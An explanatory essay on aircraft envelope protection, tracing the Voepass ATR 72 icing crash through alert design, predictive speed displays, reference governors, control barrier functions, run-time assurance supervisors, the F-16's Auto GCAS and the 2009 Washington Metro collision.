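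The nose dropped to about 5° below the horizon, and both pilots pulled back. The stick pusher activated, but the first officer pulled against it. The rudder then swung sharply to the right, for reasons CENIPA could not determine, and the aircraft rolled to 94°. At 16:21:22, 13 seconds after the stall warning, the angle of attack was about 60° and recovery was no longer possible. The aircraft spun down at about 14,000 ft/min into a residential area of Vinhedo, killing all 62 people on board.

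The controller had cleared the flight to descend at 16:21:36, 27 seconds after the stall warning.

### Missed or misunderstood

CENIPA suggests that the crew may have experienced inattentional blindness and deafness, in which people miss something in plain sight or clearly audible because their attention is on something else. CENIPA takes the terms from Arien Mack and Irvin Rock (1998) and stresses that such lapses are not wilful neglect. Both pilots were busy with the radio, briefings and checklists in the last few minutes. Earlier, they had spent much of the flight discussing the captain's personal difficulties.

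Inattentional deafness could have affected how the crew responded to the DEGRADED PERF alert, which came during a radio exchange. It cannot explain their response to the eight CRUISE SPEED LOW alerts, because these were blue lights and only the amber alerts come with a chime. The Straits Times' *Brazil report cites icing, pilot actions, safety culture in deadly Voepass crash* incorrectly describes the eight alerts as having "sounded".

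The crew clearly heard some of the chimes. CENIPA's timeline has ten: six for ice, two for the boots and two for low speed. The crew switched the boots on or off within ten seconds after five of them, including the one for INCREASE SPEED. They switched the boots off four seconds after that alert came on, and CENIPA inferred that they had mistaken its chime for another boot fault.

The misunderstanding was reasonable because the chime was the same for all these problems. A pilot had to look at the panels to tell them apart, and the crew had less reason to check because they already had a familiar explanation for the chime.

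Repeated alerts may also have made pilots less likely to respond. CENIPA found that performance alerts were common across the airline and that other crews had also failed to respond properly. Pilots treated the alerts as trivial because nothing bad had followed earlier ones. The alerts were accurate, since the aircraft did have extra drag, but an accurate alert can have the same effect on pilots as a false one if they ignore it many times without harm.

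### Changing the alerts and procedures

CENIPA found that the last three stages of alert gave the Voepass crew 2 minutes 28 seconds before the stall warning (from the final CRUISE SPEED LOW), 1 minute 42 seconds (from DEGRADED PERF) and 13 seconds (from INCREASE SPEED). Only INCREASE SPEED required the crew to accelerate immediately, from memory. The DEGRADED PERF procedure recommended a higher speed, but only in a note.

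The UK Flight Safety Committee's *ATR 72 Loss of Control in Flight* (2026) summarises the final report's recommendations. CENIPA asked EASA to revise the degraded-performance procedure so that crews recover speed earlier and more decisively. It also asked for a review of the autopilot's low-bank setting in icing and of the priority given to icing alerts.

A simple energy calculation supports acting when DEGRADED PERF appeared. The red bug was at 165 knots and the target speed was 30 knots higher, at 195. If the excess drag is ignored, reaching the target from 185 knots at 17,000 feet would have taken about 290 feet of descent, and from 171 knots about 660 feet. The traffic was about 2,000 feet below, so even the larger descent could have left the usual 1,000 feet of separation. The crew would still have needed to coordinate the descent with the controller, but they never asked for an immediate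 descent or declared an emergency. They also had more engine power available.

The low-bank setting limits bank to 15°, which would have left about 11 knots more margin in the Voepass turn than the 32° the aircraft reached. But the autopilot's route-following mode always uses the higher limit, so the crew would also have had to switch to heading mode. The existing procedure called for low bank only if they could not reach the higher speed. Making low bank the automatic response to an icing alert would remove that step, but the aircraft would turn more slowly, which could matter near high ground.

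There is a strong case for raising ATR's INCREASE SPEED alert from a caution to a warning. In ATR's system, crews decide when to respond to a caution but must act on a warning immediately. According to CENIPA, the warning category includes flight close to operational limits. INCREASE SPEED indicates that condition and requires immediate action. Apart from its flashing light, however, it looks and sounds like DEGRADED PERF.

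A distinct warning sound would make it harder to mistake low speed for a boot fault. Crews could also get used to the new sound if they heard it too often, but using it only for INCREASE SPEED would add little noise, because that alert activated only once on this flight, compared with eight times for CRUISE SPEED LOW.

ATR has since released new software for the monitor. According to the UK Flight Safety Committee, it detects degraded performance better, presents warnings more clearly and keeps caution messages on display. Keeping the messages on display could help a crew who miss a chime during a radio call, but it would do less for pilots who see the message and decide to continue. The French authority found in 2005 that some pilots were doing this.

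### Showing where the speed is going

Pilots can also see the margin shrinking before any alert activates. They are supposed to set an orange marker on the ATR's airspeed dial at the expected cruise speed. As ice slows the aircraft, the needle moves away from the orange marker towards the red one, showing how much speed the aircraft has lost and how much more it can lose before the needle reaches the red marker.

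Voepass's procedures required this, but its checklist omitted it and had no cruise section. CENIPA could not tell where the crew had set the orange marker. According to the UK Flight Safety Committee, CENIPA asked Brazil's aviation regulator to make sure operators clearly define the setting.

A marker shows the current margin, but the pilot has to judge how fast it is shrinking. Many speed tapes have a trend arrow that points to the speed the aircraft will reach in about 10 seconds if it keeps accelerating or slowing at the same rate. If the aircraft were losing 10 knots a minute, the arrow would be less than 2 knots long, which is easy to overlook. Projecting the speed further ahead would make a slow loss more obvious.

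The Voepass data show how useful a longer projection could be. When DEGRADED PERF activated, the aircraft was at 185 knots and losing 10 knots a minute. A straight-line projection gives 83 seconds until INCREASE SPEED activates at 171 knots, close to the actual 89 seconds.

A minute after the DEGRADED PERF alert, the controller told the crew to expect a descent in two minutes. By the same projection, the speed was then about 174 knots and would be 154 knots by the time they could descend, 7 knots below the minimum the monitor had calculated for the aircraft's current weight. A display showing "154 knots in two minutes" would have shown the crew that they could not wait.

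Longer projections also magnify errors. If a gust reduces airspeed by 3 knots in 10 seconds, projecting that rate for two minutes gives a loss of 36 knots. Averaging the speed over a longer period would filter out the gust but delay the response to a real loss, the same trade-off as with alerts.

A better prediction would include what the autopilot is about to do, because a straight-line projection could not have anticipated the turn. When the captain selected the new waypoint, a predictor with access to the autopilot's modes could have calculated that a 27° bank would reduce the margin by another 10 knots. It could have shown this before the turn began, while the crew could still choose a gentler bank or ask to stay on their heading.

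The prediction would also need a realistic estimate of drag, because a prediction that assumed a clean aircraft would have shown a comfortable margin. The ATR monitor already produces such an estimate, which means that much of the necessary information was on board.

These calculations establish what a display could have shown the crew, but not whether the crew would have noticed it. In the MIT experiment, most pilots failed to identify the wrong mode even though the display showed it correctly. To find out whether a predictive display helps, researchers would need to test it with pilots who are also handling the radio, a briefing and a checklist.

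### Showing whether the protection works

Pilots also need to know which protections are available. On the ATR, a green light shows that the stall warning is using its lower thresholds for icing. An amber FAULT light shows that the stick shaker and pusher are unavailable.

The FAULT light came on during the crew's earlier flight to Cascavel. Ice had probably built up on the right angle-of-attack vane because its heater was working intermittently. Once the two vanes had disagreed by more than 4° for more than five seconds, the computers disabled both the shaker and the pusher, so the crew temporarily had no stall warning in icing conditions, when they were most likely to need it.

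This alert had the same chime and master caution light as the other amber alerts. The aircraft's computer stored 51 alert messages from that flight, and the heater message alone came up 16 times. A label such as "NO STALL WARNING" beside the airspeed would show the consequence of the fault more directly. Pilots could then watch their speed more closely without remembering what the FAULT light meant.

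Even a working stall warning may come too late in severe icing. CENIPA notes that the Voepass aircraft was outside its certified conditions, so the warning angles were no longer reliable. The airframe started shaking about eight seconds before the stick shaker activated. The green light that confirms the icing thresholds are active does not show whether those thresholds are too high for the conditions.

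### Warnings through the controls

A pilot can feel a force on the controls while looking elsewhere. On the Boeing 777, the column becomes heavier as the wing nears a stall, so the pilot can also feel the margin shrinking. But this works only if the pilot is holding the controls. On the Voepass flight, the autopilot flew the aircraft until the stall warning and trimmed away the forces that a pilot flying by hand would have felt.

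The crew got their strongest physical cue when the stick pusher moved the columns forward, but they pulled back. They had also pulled back a moment earlier, just after the stall, which CENIPA thought might have been an instinctive reaction to seeing the nose below the horizon. A pilot who is still reacting this way may pull against the pusher instead of taking it as a cue to lower the nose.

On the ATR, resisting the pusher can also reduce its effect. The pusher acts only on the left column, and a link connects the two columns and their elevators. If one elevator jams, the pilots can break the link by applying a force difference of 52 daN, about the weight of 53 kg, and fly with the other elevator. When the first officer pulled against the pusher, the force broke the link. The pusher could then move only the left elevator, though the angle of attack still fell from 24° to about 16°.

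## Calculating how much of a target the limits allow

An autopilot could also use a projection like the one that could have warned the Voepass crew. If the projection showed that the speed would be too low in two minutes, the autopilot could reduce its target now. Control engineers have several ways to calculate the size of the reduction, and some come with a mathematical proof that the system will stay within its limits. The proofs rely on assumptions that ice, gusts or wrong data can make false.

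### Windup

Many controllers include an integral term, which grows for as long as an error lasts. This term removes small, persistent errors, such as an autothrottle settling 1 m/s short of its target speed. If the engines reach full thrust and the error remains, the term keeps growing but can't increase thrust, a problem called integrator windup.

Suppose an autothrottle's integral term adds 0.1 percentage points of thrust per second for each m/s of speed error. The engines are at 100% in a steep climb, and the aircraft stays 5 m/s too slow for a minute. The term grows by 30 points, so the controller now demands 130%. When the aircraft levels off and regains its target speed, the demand is still 130%, so the engines stay at full thrust. If nothing else reduces the demand, the aircraft has to fly 5 m/s too fast for another minute to cancel the extra 30 points.

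The usual remedy, anti-windup, feeds the difference between the demanded and actual thrust back into the integral term, I:

demand = proportional term + I

thrust = demand, capped at 100%

dI/dt = 0.1 × speed error + (thrust − demand)/2

When the demand is below 100%, the last term is zero. Above that cap, the term holds I down, so the demand settles at 101% instead of rising to 130%. The engines then come off full thrust almost as soon as the speed recovers.

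Anti-windup prevents the overshoot but does not protect the airspeed during the climb. It still matters for methods that do protect the airspeed, because a protection that overrides a controller's output leaves an error that the controller cannot remove. Autenrieb (2025) warns in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* that this can cause windup.

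### Capping the target

In the earlier climb example, an aircraft flying at 90 m/s with spare thrust equal to 0.045 of its weight could sustain a climb of 4.05 m/s, not the commanded 5 m/s. The autopilot could cap its target at that rate and recalculate the cap as the air thins.

A cap on the target works less well for quantities that change quickly, because a controller can overshoot a safe target. Autenrieb demonstrated this with a simulated missile flying at Mach 2.7. A cap reduced the commanded angle of attack from 15° to the limit of 10°, but with a fast controller the missile still briefly exceeded the limit. A slower controller kept the missile within the limit, but it would also respond slowly when the missile was far from any limit.

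### Reference governors

A reference governor sits between the operator's target and the controller. It predicts how the aircraft and its controller will respond to a possible target, then passes on the closest one that keeps the whole predicted response inside the limits. The classical version, as *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes it, searches between the last target it passed on and the one the operator wants:

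new target = last target + κ × (desired target − last target)

Here κ is a number from 0 to 1, and the governor uses the largest value that passes the test. A value of 1 applies the operator's full target, and a value of 0 keeps the old one.

*Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of safe combinations of target and aircraft state. If the current combination is in the set, holding the target constant keeps the aircraft inside its limits from then on, so the governor always has the safe fallback that its guarantee depends on.

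The prediction has to extend far enough ahead. Suppose the minimum speed in the climb example is 80 m/s. At a constant climb of 5 m/s, the aircraft reaches that speed after about 75 seconds, so a governor that predicts only one minute ahead would pass on the full command. Fifteen seconds later, the prediction would show a violation. The old target would no longer be a safe fallback, and it would be the same as the desired target, so every value of κ would give 5 m/s.

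A climb of 4.5 m/s takes about 2 minutes 15 seconds to bring the speed down to 80 m/s. If the governor has to allow for the target staying constant indefinitely, it can permit only 4.05 m/s, the same as the cap. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues can check a finite number of steps because they start with a stable system, in which the effects of a disturbance die away. Speed at fixed thrust and a fixed climb rate is not stable, because a small loss of speed makes the next loss larger.

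When there are several targets, a command governor can search all the safe combinations instead of only those along a single line. *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (2021) notes that describing the safe set usually takes many inequalities, and uses a simulated F-16 to test a version that needs less computing time and memory.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control plans a sequence of future control moves instead of testing one constant target. At each time step, the computer does the following:

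1. It measures the present state.
2. It finds the sequence of moves that gives the smallest predicted error while keeping every predicted state inside the limits.
3. It applies the first move and discards the rest.
4. It repeats the calculation with new measurements.

Designers usually guarantee that a valid plan will always exist by requiring each plan to end in a state from which a simple, known controller could keep the system within its limits indefinitely. At the next step, the rest of the old plan followed by that controller is then a valid plan. If the model is exact and the first calculation has a solution, every later calculation also has one.

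This method can deliberately use up some of the speed margin. In the climb example, the aircraft could climb at 5 m/s for a minute, which reduces its speed to about 82.4 m/s, and then at 3.7 m/s, which holds that speed. It could also climb steadily at 4.05 m/s. Both plans respect the limit. After one minute, the aircraft is 57 metres higher under the first plan, but the steady climb overtakes it less than three minutes later. A controller that plans only one minute ahead and aims for height would choose the first plan, even if the pilot would be better off with the steady climb.

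### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses the distance to a limit as a single number, B, which is positive inside the limit and zero on it. The rule restricts how fast B may fall:

dB/dt ≥ −aB

The constant a is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the limit, B may fall quickly. The allowed rate shrinks as the limit approaches and reaches zero at the limit itself, so a system that starts inside stays inside. For B to qualify as a control barrier function, some available control must satisfy the rule in every state inside the limit. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of B in place of aB.)

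At each moment, a safety filter takes the controller's command and finds the closest command that satisfies the rule. With several controls, this is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

In the climb example, B is V − 80. Combining the rule with the energy equation gives the highest climb rate, c, that the filter allows:

c ≤ V[(T − D)/W + a(V − 80)/g]

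With a at 0.005 per second and constant spare thrust, the results are as follows.

| Airspeed (m/s) | Climb that holds speed (m/s) | Speed loss allowed (m/s²) | Speed loss at a 5 m/s climb (m/s²) | Highest climb allowed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.3 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 4.05 | 0.050 | 0.104 | 4.5 |
| 85 | 3.8 | 0.025 | 0.136 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.172 | 3.6 |

At 90 m/s, the commanded climb would use up speed about twice as fast as the rule allows, so the filter reduces the climb rate to 4.5 m/s, or roughly 890 ft/min. That is more than the 4.05 m/s cap because the filter lets the aircraft trade some of its margin for height. If the aircraft always climbs at the highest rate allowed, the margin halves every 2 minutes 19 seconds and never reaches zero.

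A larger value of a would postpone the reduction. At 0.02 per second, the filter would allow the full 5 m/s until the speed fell to about 86 m/s. But no choice of a allows more than 3.6 m/s at 80 m/s, so the autopilot has to reduce the climb rate below the 5 m/s target by the time the speed falls to 80 m/s. In this simplified model it could make the whole cut instantly at that speed, but a real aircraft takes time to lower its nose.

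Autenrieb found the same trade-off with the missile's fins, which can move at up to 90° per second. Every filter setting he tried kept the angle of attack below a 15° limit when the command was 20°. One of the later-acting settings drove the fins to their maximum rate, and he chose a gentler one.

### Filtering the target or the control

Autenrieb's filter changes the fin command after the controller has calculated it. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can eliminate a carefully tuned controller's tolerance for error. Engineers measure that tolerance by the gain margin, how much stronger or weaker the controller's response can become before the system goes unstable, and the phase margin, how much extra delay it can absorb. In a simple simulated example, the controller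 could tolerate a change in gain of about 2.5 times and a phase lag of 47°, but both margins fell to zero when the filter was active.

The equations suggest that this result comes partly from how the example is set up. The limit applies to the rate at which the controlled quantity changes. While the filter holds that rate at its limit, no feedback corrects the quantity toward its target. An autopilot that gives up altitude to hold a minimum speed behaves similarly. In the simulation, the system still reached its target once the filter stopped limiting the rate.

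Their alternative is to filter the target using a combined model of the aircraft and its controller. This filter is a reference governor that uses a barrier function instead of a long prediction. It does not change the control law, which could make it easier to add to an aircraft that regulators have already certified. In simulation, it kept a missile inside its limits during aggressive manoeuvres.

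The filter reacts to the aircraft's state, so it adds a feedback path that can reduce the controller's stability margin. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore calculate how strongly the filter may react before it uses up that margin. A large value of the constant a makes the filter less restrictive away from the limit but can make it react more strongly once active, while a small value makes it intervene earlier.

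### When the model is wrong

Every calculation so far has used a spare thrust of 0.045. Suppose ice has cut it to 0.035, but the filter still uses the old figure. At 80 m/s, the filter allows a climb of 3.6 m/s, and the aircraft loses about 11 knots a minute instead of holding its speed.

Below 80 m/s, B is negative, and the rule requires the speed to increase. The filter keeps reducing the climb rate, but it also keeps overestimating the thrust. The two effects balance when

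80 − V = g × (error in spare thrust)/a = 9.81 × 0.01/0.005 ≈ 20 m/s

The speed would therefore settle at about 60 m/s if the wing did not stall first. An error of 1% of the aircraft's weight moves the real limit by 20 m/s. Making *a* ten times larger would cut this shift to 2 m/s, but the intervention would come later and more abruptly.

Autenrieb's missile simulations had the same weakness. When he added a steady disturbance, or made three of the aerodynamic coefficients 10% to 40% lower than the filter assumed, the standard filter failed to keep the angle of attack within its limit, and so did capping the target. He then added a second rule that drives the missile back whenever it crosses the limit. This rule worked in both tests, but it acts only after the limit has been crossed. For a minimum-speed limit, that may be acceptable if the designer has set the limit well above the stall speed.

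Designers can also allow for the worst case in advance. If spare thrust might be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.055, the designer has to base a cap that holds speed on 0.035, which allows a climb of 3.15 m/s on every flight, with or without ice. If the designer allows for a loss of 0.05, the cap becomes a descent of 0.45 m/s, so the autopilot can never climb. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues describe the general problem, in which the set of safe targets shrinks as the assumed disturbances grow and eventually becomes empty.

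Their solution is to estimate the disturbance during flight and guard only against the error in the estimate. In the climb example, the energy equation gives

(T − D)/W = c/V + (dV/dt)/g

An aircraft flying at 90 m/s should hold its speed while climbing at 4.05 m/s. If it is slowing by 0.1 m/s², its spare thrust must be about 0.035 of its weight, and the autopilot can reduce its target accordingly. The method suits disturbances that change slowly, and has been applied to simulated aircraft with icy wings and uncertain elevator behaviour.

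Measuring deceleration shows the extra drag but not how far ice has raised the stalling speed, so the aircraft could hold 80 m/s perfectly and still be too slow. *Reference Governor Design in the Presence of Uncertain Polynomial Constraints* (2022) deals with limits that depend on unknown constants, using the pitch motion of a civilian aircraft as its example. Treating the unknowns as constant is reasonable for a loading error but less so for ice that is still building up.

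### When no action satisfies every limit

A wing's stall and its maximum load cannot conflict as limits, because both set an upper limit on angle of attack and a controller that stays within the stricter one stays within both. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) takes this approach. Which limit is stricter depends on speed. If an aircraft stalls at 70 m/s in level flight, then at a speed of V m/s its wing can produce lift of up to (V/70)² times the aircraft's weight before stalling. With a load limit of 2.5 g, the stricter limit is therefore stall below about 111 m/s and load above that speed.

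Limits that require opposite actions are harder to handle. Suppose the aircraft has slowed to 80 m/s and ice has increased its drag until it exceeds full thrust by 2% of the aircraft's weight. To keep its speed, the aircraft has to descend at 1.6 m/s, or about 315 ft/min. If it is already at the lowest safe altitude above a mountain, no rate of climb or descent satisfies both limits. The quadratic program has no solution, and the guarantee no longer applies because it assumed that a safe control existed.

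*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) combines stall, overspeed and minimum altitude limits in one barrier function for a small aircraft. The function's value is the smallest of the margins to these limits, so the filter has a single rule to apply. Combining the limits doesn't guarantee that a safe action exists, so the paper also gives conditions under which the combined function is a true barrier function.

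The number of control inputs also matters. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) tests a filter on a simulated aircraft at 25,000 feet with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load, but only two control inputs. A filter designed for the first two limits let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, which was above its limit. A filter designed for all three kept the load to 0.00771 g and respected the other two limits. The proof covers only a simplified linear model of the aircraft, though results from the more realistic simulation support it.

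If a conflict remains possible, designers have to decide in advance which limit the system may break. Cirrus made a similar choice when it let its autopilot hold altitude until the stall warning but give up a climb rate earlier. Safety filters often let the computer break a limit but apply a large penalty in the optimisation, with larger penalties for more important limits. The filter can then always produce a command, though the aircraft may still end up outside its envelope.

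It is better to avoid the conflict in the first place. A controller with data on the mountain and the forecast ice could reject a course towards them while the aircraft still had height and speed to spare. To do that, it would have to predict much further ahead than a few seconds or minutes, using information that many autopilots do not have.

### Results from fighter aircraft

Much of the research on these methods uses fighters, because their pilots make large, sudden commands that can take the aircraft out of control. *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (Altunkaya, Çatak and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 study in which Simon, Härkegård and Löfberg tested command governors in the simulator for the Swedish Gripen fighter. The governors greatly reduced how far the aircraft overshot its angle-of-attack and load limits. They work only if those limits are known beforehand,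 and Altunkaya and colleagues wanted a method without that requirement.

Their method, dynamic command saturation, calculates the turning forces that a simulated F-16's control surfaces can produce in the next instant, given their positions and how fast they can move. If a manoeuvre needs more than 70% of the available force, the computer reduces the pilot's command. The researchers ran over 3,000 cases at each of two altitudes, with sudden, simultaneous commands for angle of attack and roll rate. The range of manoeuvres that stayed stable was 34% larger at sea level and 55% larger at 10,000 feet than under conventional fixed limits.

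The method did not save every manoeuvre, and it protects control of the aircraft but not its structure. In one demonstration, the load approached 15 g, while the F-16's design limit is 9 g. The aircraft might have been breaking up even though the pilot would have kept control, so the method would need a separate load limit before anyone could use it in flight.

Yin, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft*, replaced the sharp edge of the envelope with a gradual one. They simulated 10,000 short flights of a tailless Lockheed Martin fighter design forward in time to find which states it could reach from steady flight, and another 10,000 backward in time to find which states it could return from. They scored each state from 0 to 1, with higher scores for states that more of these flights passed through. The score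 is a relative density, so 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of recovery.

They tested two ways of using the scores. One cut off any command that crossed a threshold, and the other adjusted commands throughout the manoeuvre, more strongly as the score fell. Both kept the aircraft under control in two manoeuvres, one of which demanded a 90° angle of attack. The researchers had picked these manoeuvres because the unprotected aircraft lost control in them, so the tests show that the protections can work but not how often they do.

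The simulated flights lasted at most 1.5 seconds, too short for speed or altitude to change much, and the system has no protection for either. In the climb example, the aircraft slows by only about 0.15 m/s in that time. A protection that can stop a fighter from tumbling may therefore not prevent the slow loss of speed that stalled the Citation and the DC-10.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) takes barrier functions beyond simulation, describing a filter running on the VISTA F-16, a US Air Force research jet. Working out a barrier function for a full aircraft is difficult, so the filter relies on a backup manoeuvre prepared in advance. The onboard computer checks that this manoeuvre remains a safe option by predicting how close the aircraft would come to its limits if it began the manoeuvre now. As the predicted margin shrinks, the filter blends in more of the backup manoeuvre and less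 of the original command.

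## Separate supervisors that override the controller

A simpler design switches completely to the backup, whereas the VISTA F-16's filter blends it in. One component tracks the target, while a separate limit supervisor checks each command and takes over when the system is about to lose its last safe way to recover. Run-time assurance is the general term for this kind of checking while the system is running, and the Simplex architecture is the version that uses a switch.

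### The last moment to switch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of a supervisor that can override a primary controller, which may be a person, an autopilot or other software. A monitor tracks the system's state, a backup controller can make the system safe, and decision logic determines which controller's command to use and when to return control to the primary controller.

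Choosing when to switch to the backup controller is the hard part, because a system can be within its limits but already unable to avoid exceeding them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. The supervisor therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of states from which the backup can still prevent a crash.

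A car at speed v that brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s with brakes that give 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. A supervisor that runs ten times a second could do the following:

1. It receives the primary controller's command, which is to continue at 20 m/s.
2. It calculates where the car will be a tenth of a second later, which is 2 metres closer to the wall.
3. It simulates full braking from that point.
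4. If the car would stop in time, it lets the command through. Otherwise, it brakes immediately.

At 30 metres from the wall, the next step would leave 28 metres, which is enough to brake, so the car continues. At 28 metres, the next step would leave 26, which is still enough. At 26 metres, the next step would leave only 24, so the supervisor brakes and the car stops one metre from the wall. The backup is certain to work because the previous check simulated braking from 26 metres.

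If the road is wet and the same car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² in the model, it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

There is rarely a simple formula for an aircraft's recoverable states. Engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that for complex systems this region may be much smaller than the true one, so the supervisor intervenes unnecessarily. Simulating the backup during operation avoids this, but predictions become less accurate further into the future. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one time step and switching to the backup as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

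### Why the main controller can go unverified

In the car example, the supervisor stops the car regardless of how the primary controller generates its commands, even if those commands are random. Engineers can therefore concentrate on verifying the supervisor, and they don't have to repeat that work whenever someone updates the primary controller.

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), which applies Simplex to drones, describes a complex controller that may be impossible to verify and a safety controller that performs less well but is simple enough to test exhaustively.

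Even the backup can be unverified if the monitor checks each escape plan before the system uses it. If the latest plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed.

Hobbs and colleagues caution that a supervisor does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. Suppose the supervisor fails once in every million times it has to act. If the primary controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, the combination fails about once in a billion hours, which is "extremely improbable" in certification terms. If the controller gives one every hour, the combination fails about once in a million hours. These rates hold only if the two fail independently, which is unlikely if they share a sensor or a computer.

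### Handing control back

The simplest supervisor returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. In the car, this could happen after braking for a tenth of a second. The primary controller would then accelerate, the supervisor would brake again, and the two could alternate several times a second. This switching, called chattering, wears out machinery and alarms passengers.

One remedy is to latch the backup so that it stays in control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as an operator's approval. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions, which avoids a sudden handover. But the mixed command matches neither the verified command nor the primary controller's, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time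 Identification* (2026) notes that such designs are difficult to certify formally.

### The F-16's ground collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. He was unconscious and could not respond to an automatic voice warning to pull up or to his instructor, who called "recover" over the radio three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

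On the F-16, Auto GCAS has a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, which pilots already know from their training. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. It starts the recovery when the predicted path meets the buffer, and releases control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

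Hobbs and colleagues list the collision avoidance system's design priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

To avoid false fly-ups, the designers needed to know when an alert pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The student's aircraft was falling at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so at that rate it would lose over 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

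The "do no harm" rules also leave gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS does not act during aerial refuelling, at a very high angle of attack, at too low a speed, or when a system it depends on has failed. The speed rule exists because a 5 g pull would stall the wing below 2.24 times the level stalling speed.

The system's record is good, though incomplete. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure over 103 test flights. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force, put the count at 10 pilots and nine F-16s saved in May 2020, according to Defence Blog. These saves are stronger evidence than most claims of prevented accidents, because it is fairly clear that an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would have crashed.

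The evidence on nuisance activations is weaker. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98% reliable. But a 2% failure rate would have produced about 33 failures in 1,670 fly-ups, so the two figures must measure different things. Neither shows how many fly-ups in normal service were unnecessary.

The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths to ground collisions. The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two more aircraft types.

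The loss of an F-16V in Taiwan illustrates how a fault in shared equipment could disable a supervisor when the pilot most needs it. The aircraft disappeared on the night of 6 January 2026 after its pilot reported a fault in the mission computer. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the fault kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and the accident renewed calls to install it. But a former F-16 instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS uses data from the mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed.

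### Train operation and train protection

Backup protection is easier on railways because a train can stop. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how the Washington Metro gives the target and the limit to separate subsystems. Automatic train operation accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. Automatic train protection sets the maximum speed according to which sections of track ahead are occupied, and the train brakes if it exceeds that speed. This protection also applies when a person is driving.

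Equipment detects trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails of each section. If the signal reaches the far end, a relay rises and the section counts as vacant. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the relay drops and the section counts as occupied. A broken cable or a power cut also drops the relay, so the system responds to many faults as if a train were present. A train that receives no speed command gets a limit of 0 mph and stops.

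This design is fail-safe as long as faults remove the signal, but in June 2009 a fault near Fort Totten station created a false signal. Technicians replaced a trackside component and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. At that setting, a stray signal from the transmitter leaked through the equipment rack to the receiver, which accepted it as the real signal. The relay therefore stayed up even with a train on the track, and almost every train that passed through the section over five days went undetected.

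Most of those trains rolled through into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, train 214 entered the faulty section in heavy traffic at about 25 mph, below its permitted speed of 45 mph. Once the whole train was in the section, it lost its speed commands and stopped.

The train's speed mattered because it affected whether the whole train would stop within the section. The section was 738 feet long and the six-car train about 450 feet, which left about 290 feet in front of it. By a rough calculation, a train braking at 1 m/s² needs about 205 feet to stop from 25 mph and 665 feet from 45 mph. At the permitted speed, the front of the train would probably have reached the next section.

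Train 112, under automatic operation, had stopped behind another train. After 39 seconds, the track ahead appeared vacant and train 112's speed limit returned to 55 mph. Automatic operation caps its target speed at the limit, so the wrong limit also produced a wrong target, and the train accelerated. Its operator could not see the stopped train until it was too late. She applied the emergency brake, but the collision killed her and eight others.

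The brakes worked, and the train would have stopped if the monitor had detected the one ahead. The protection system calculated speeds only from the current state of the track. It kept no record of where trains had been a moment earlier, so it could not reject a train's disappearance as impossible.

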